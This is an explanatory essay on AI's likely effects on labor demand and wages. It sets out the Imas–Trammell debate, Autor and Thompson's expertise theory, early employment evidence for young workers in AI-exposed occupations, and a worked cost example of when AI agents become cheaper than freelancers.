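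Albrecht asks what would have to happen for demand for labor to reach zero. A cup of coffee pays the barista, but also the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and whoever built the truck. Labor demand disappears only if every dollar that anyone spends passes through no human hand at any stage. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and the other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance and skilled trades, in which at least 30 percent of the price pays for human work. Labor then still receives at least

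0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent of all income.

The arithmetic is right, but it rules out zero only if one already accepts the 15 percent. It also gives labor's share of income, not a wage. Labor now gets about 60 percent. With the same number of workers, the economy would have to become 13 times as large before 4.5 percent of it paid them what they earn today. That would take about 130 years at 2 percent annual growth, or 27 years at 10 percent. Albrecht is right that pay can rise while labor's share falls, but only if the economy grows fast enough.

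Imas and Trammell disagree about whether the 15 percent would survive. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas expects workers to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer is paying for. He draws on work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who find that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for relational services such as restaurants, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, Imas and Graelin Mandel found that people would pay 44 percent more for a human-made print if it was the only copy, but only 21 percent more for an AI-made one.

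The history of horses gives his argument some support. Kilby thinks the best count for 2003 is the industry's figure of 9.2 million, which is about three times the number in 1960. Nearly all of this recovery came from people who wanted a horse for its own sake, to ride or to keep. Still, there were only about an eighth as many horses per American in 2003 as in 1915.

Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starts by showing how little it would take for Imas to be right. Let a consumer's satisfaction be

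10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. People in this example care far more about goods, and can live well without any services. But no quantity of goods can give them more than 10 units of satisfaction, so as goods pile up their price collapses. With L fixed at 1, raising K from 1 to 10 raises labor's share of spending from 9 percent to 99 percent.

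He then argues that the limit of 10 will rise because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. He replaces the first term with N × (1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the range of goods that exist, and lets N grow as fast as K. Labor's share is then half when both are 1, 9 percent when both are 10, and 1 percent when both are 100. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want and spend the rest of their money on singers, but they bought cars and phones instead. Plenty of people still like original Coca-Cola, but its share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to under a fifth today because rivals kept inventing other drinks.

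Trammell gives three other reasons. People might turn down human services even if they were free, because they could spend an evening on something better than a human performer. Beachfront land and patented goods are also scarce and will compete with labor for rich people's money. Those who care most about status may seek it by owning the most capital, and they will end up with most of the wealth.

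Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. He has in mind doctors, teachers and nurses, whose patients and pupils might still pay for the part a person does even if AI took over most of the tasks. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, but these jobs grew while no machine could do them, so their growth doesn't show how much customers care about having a person. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell also objected to predicting future spending from how the rich spend today. The rich have probably bought more human service than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on performers.

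Trammell has the better argument about the long run, because Imas's evidence compares richer and poorer people who choose from the same set of goods, and AI will change that set. Imas may well be right about the next decade or two. They disagree less than they seem to, since Imas accepts that labor's share may shrink, and Trammell thinks wages may rise while it does. Neither has the data to settle the question. Imas told Patel that economists would need to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person involved, and that nobody has collected such data.

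### Manual and in-person work as a refuge

If AI takes over office work before robots can do much, displaced office workers could look for jobs that need hands or a human presence. There may be plenty of these jobs, but newcomers would compete with the people already in them. Suppose 30 million office workers joined the 50 million in care, teaching and hospitality. If customers spent no more on these services, average pay would fall by more than a third. Spending would have to rise by 60 percent to prevent that, which would take about 19 years at 2.5 percent growth a year. Pay might therefore fall little in a slow transition but a lot in a fast one. Even slow transitions have hurt the people who had to change jobs. Imas cites research on American telephone operators, whom automatic exchanges gradually replaced between 1920 and 1940. They found other work, mostly at lower pay.

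Capable robots would threaten some of these remaining jobs more than others. A roofer is safe today because no machine can do the job, and few homeowners would care if one did. A therapist is safer, as long as clients want to talk to a person. Albrecht's surviving 15 percent includes both kinds of work, so good robots could shrink it even if people's tastes never changed. Even in face-to-face jobs, customers may not value the human contact. Trammell notes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber.

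The rule about machine rents also applies to robots. Suppose a robot costs $50,000, lasts three years and works 16 hours a day. That comes to about $2.85 an hour before power and repairs. If it works half as fast as a roofer, the most a roofer could earn is about $5.70 an hour, less than the federal minimum wage. While robots are scarce, they will rent for much more, and roofers could earn very good wages for a time.

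In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee pointed out that no robot could clear a table as well as a busboy. They were confident that people would stay more dexterous than robots, but only for about the next decade, which has now passed. Engines replaced most horses in towns in about 15 years, but took about 40 on farms, where the work was more varied and early machines could do only part of it. Robots could spread just as unevenly, and a plumber who works in old houses may keep good pay long after a warehouse packer has lost it.

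## Why do David Autor and others doubt that this time is different?

Horses gained nothing when tractors took over half their work, but people in that position have sometimes been paid more. David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT have a theory of when this happens, based on what they call expertise, which is valuable, scarce knowledge needed for a task. Their lecture slides *Expertise* (2026) compare crossing guards, whose median pay in the United States is $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult could quickly learn to be a crossing guard.

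Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do. If a machine takes over the simpler tasks, the harder ones remain, fewer people qualify, and pay rises. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment grows and pay falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers have taken over since 1980. Software did the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the problems that needed judgment. Scanners and inventory systems did the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing and left them to count and stock shelves. Autor and Thompson (2025), in the journal article *Expertise*, report what happened next, with pay adjusted for inflation:

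| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks had been better paid, but their pay fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent.

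Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Separately from expertise, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

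Another possible reason for the fall in accounting clerks' employment is that fewer clerks could now do all the bookkeeping anyone wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly as that output gets cheaper. The reason for the fall matters for policy because training more clerks would raise employment only if a shortage of qualified people was holding it down.

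The results are also relative to the average occupation, so they help predict which workers will gain on others but can't show that the average worker will do well. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, software first took over most of the thinking, and the company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. The remaining jobs may be more technical and better paid, but that does little to help the people who would have had the others.

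### Work that did not exist before

Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on AI, that people keep inventing new work, meaning specialties that require newly developed expertise. About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Without new work, people would eventually run out of tasks as machines took them over. Autor and Thompson call the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master the "lump of expertise fallacy."

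The 60 percent figure seems to contradict CGP Grey, who found that almost all the biggest occupations were a century old. But Grey counted broad occupations, which can include newer specialties such as intensive care nursing. His list therefore doesn't show how much the work within old occupations has changed. The 60 percent figure, in turn, probably overstates how many people do something nobody did in 1940, because official lists can be late to add existing jobs. Autor and Thompson note that American statistical agencies did not recognize sommeliers before 2010, although restaurants had long employed them.

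New work has rarely gone to the people whose old work disappeared. In the postwar United States, it usually went to young, skilled workers, according to a study covered in *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (MIT News, 2026). Autor and Thompson argue that new work, unlike more of the same old work, is valuable to workers because few people can do it yet. By the same reasoning, any extra pay should shrink as more people learn to do it.

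The history of new work is good evidence that people will keep thinking of things to do, but weaker evidence that employers will need people to do them. When a new task appeared in the past, people did it until engineers had studied it and written out the steps for a machine. An AI system that learns from examples could shorten that interval to almost nothing. Anton Korinek made this objection in *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary?* (2026), a New York Times discussion with Autor and Sarin. He said new jobs will emerge, "but the machines will learn them faster and do them more cheaply".

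AI seems to have created some jobs so far. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 6 percent said they had gotten a job that did not exist before AI, and about 3 percent said they had lost one to AI since 2023. Both groups are small, and respondents judged for themselves whether AI was the cause. The 3 percent also doesn't count people who missed out on a job because of AI.

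### How far Autor disagrees

Autor accepts more of the pessimists' case than his reputation as an optimist suggests. But he and Thompson say it is "false" that AI is the first technology to give machines uniquely human abilities. Sewing clothes and processing information were uniquely human until machines did them, and most tools, from chainsaws to pocket calculators, outperform people at the tasks they are made for. They also deny that earlier automation moved predictably from less skilled to more skilled work, citing the skilled artisans whom factories displaced.

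Yet Autor and Thompson write that AI differs "profoundly" from earlier machines in how it acquires abilities. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". People can ride a bicycle or recognize a friend's face in a baby photograph without being able to state the rules they follow. Programmers could not write out these rules either, but AI systems learn them from examples, which removes the main barrier to automating such work. A defender of the claim that AI replaces minds could use this argument.

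They are "highly confident" that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. In some fields, people may work alongside AI only briefly, as happened in chess, where teams of humans and computers beat either alone until human help no longer improved the computers' play.

In one of their two long-run scenarios, human labor loses all its scarcity value, leaving most people with nothing to sell. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not survive if most citizens looked like claimants rather than contributors. They also think a steep fall in labor's share over the next decade or two could cause a political crisis while plenty of people still had jobs. They are optimistic that this is not coming soon, but as a hedge they propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. They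 also want wage insurance for people who must take worse-paid jobs. An American program paid workers displaced by trade half the difference between their old and new wages, which got them back to work about three months sooner.

In the New York Times discussion, which Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarized on his blog, Korinek argued that investment is more revealing than employment figures. He said investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies because they expected AI to replace labor across much of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had seven or eight employees for each billion dollars of market value, compared with 2,200 at Walmart. Autor replied that Silicon Valley had never employed many people either, yet American employment grew strongly during its rise. Korinek conceded that the investors could be wrong, and added that the historical link between technology and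 rising wages could fail too. Autor's reply is fair, since the number of people a company employs shows little about how its products affect other people's jobs. But Silicon Valley's earlier products needed people to use them, and Korinek is asking about products that might not need people.

Autor and Korinek met again in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026, with Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab, as MIT's *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026) records. Autor said that technology "creates new expertise and new work" as well as automating, and that he did not expect human judgment and empathy to lose their economic value. Gimbel argued against generalizing from coding, the occupation AI has changed most visibly. Coding is unusual because programmers can run a program to see whether it works, and AI companies have enormous archives of code to train on, whereas a company may wait a year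 to learn whether its sales strategy was any good. Gimbel still expects a shock, and says in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that the pressing question is "how painful is it going to be?"

Other critics think the debate wrongly blames technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes decades of slow wage growth to policies that weakened workers' bargaining position. That may well explain the past, but bargaining power depends on employers needing workers, so it would protect people less in an economy where machines could replace them completely.

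### What has happened to employment

Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. The most closely watched study of exposed occupations, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to that of their peers in other occupations, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

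In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists put the gap at 19 percent in June 2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier on the same simpler measure. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, young workers' employment had fallen about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19 percent. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Total employment in the payroll sample rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations, according to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

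Economists at Google instead blamed higher interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports, while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies or the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. They split occupations by sensitivity to interest rates and found that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind in both halves. The gap also kept widening well after rates peaked.

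This makes interest rates an unlikely main cause, though the data on rate sensitivity were coarse and did not separate young workers from old. In the reply, the economists also reported that once they allowed for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, so something other than AI probably caused part of the earlier fall. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and in their August update they add that the gap shrinks when they account for education, is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and partly began before AI was in wide use.

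Two later studies with different data reached different results. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations took longer to find new jobs but weren't losing jobs any faster. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu 2026) used a national household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Both studies can be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is missing from ADP's count of young programmers, but she isn't unemployed.

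The declines are concentrated where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice have done better. This fits Autor and Thompson's general idea but not one of their predictions. They expected AI to take over junior programmers' most expert tasks, which would lower starting pay and might draw more people into the field. So far, employment has fallen among young workers in exposed jobs, while base pay has hardly changed. The accounting clerks may be a better comparison, with AI taking over the simpler tasks that beginners used to do, so that the occupation needs fewer beginners. This result is also a problem for the argument from new work, because young, skilled workers used to fill the new jobs.

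By November there were signs of wider effects. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment in the Job Market* (Wilkins, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting on a Goldman Sachs analysis that found unemployment rising with AI exposure in finance, telecommunications and administration as well as in technology. If that holds up, coding will look less like a special case. A separate analysis found that productivity growth in the three industries using AI most had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 percent a year since 2022. Smaller staffs could account for part of that increase, and the Financial Times cautioned that the data covered only the United States.

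### What economists expect

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists how AI would affect the economy. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Bharat Chandar counts eight who expected no net change in the number of jobs, five who expected net losses and two who expected growth. His count leaves one answer missing. Everyone who answered expected AI to raise productivity. The five who predicted losses were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers.

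The tally is less informative than it looks because the question set no date and didn't define a net loss. Chandar had in mind the share of adults aged roughly 25 to 54 who will be working or looking for work in about 50 years. He expects that share to fall mostly because income from capital or the government will make people rich enough to stop working. Nearly everyone could therefore be better off even if his forecast of fewer jobs is right.

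Workers could also be worse off even if the number of jobs doesn't change. Chandar points out that people who need wages to live will keep working, so a fall in demand for labor may reduce their pay or hours instead. In Korinek and Stiglitz's basic model, everyone stays employed while wages drop. An economist who fully accepted that model could have told the Journal that AI would eliminate no jobs on balance.

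### Why capability and employment can diverge

AI agents have improved much faster than employment has changed. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

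A rising score need not affect employment smoothly. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it takes $150 of a manager's time. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost of trying AI first is then

$170 + (1 − success rate) × $1,000.

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the client's average cost is $1,145, so the client won't use AI. The cost falls to $757 at 41.3 percent and $270 at 90 percent. In this example, AI starts to save the client money at a success rate of 17 percent. Below that level, even large improvements in AI take no work from freelancers. Above it, freelancers lose every project the AI gets right, unless lower prices bring in more projects. The threshold is much higher where mistakes are expensive or hard to spot.

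The payroll data end in June 2026, five months before Anthropic published the 41.3 percent figure, and firms need time to reorganize around what a new model can do. Firms that cut back have so far done so mainly by hiring fewer beginners, which takes years to shrink a workforce.

Freelance projects are also self-contained, each with a description and a finished product. Most jobs don't split up so neatly, as Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), quoted in Chicago Booth Review. So an agent could complete nearly every project in the index and still not be able to replace an employee who spends the day working out what the client wants.

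Employers may also keep people whom AI could replace. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did. He treats whether AI should replace the others as a separate question, because young economists learn by doing that work. Autor and Thompson see the same problem for private firms, which cannot all rely on hiring people who gained their experience elsewhere. But a firm that trains beginners may lose them to a competitor, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.
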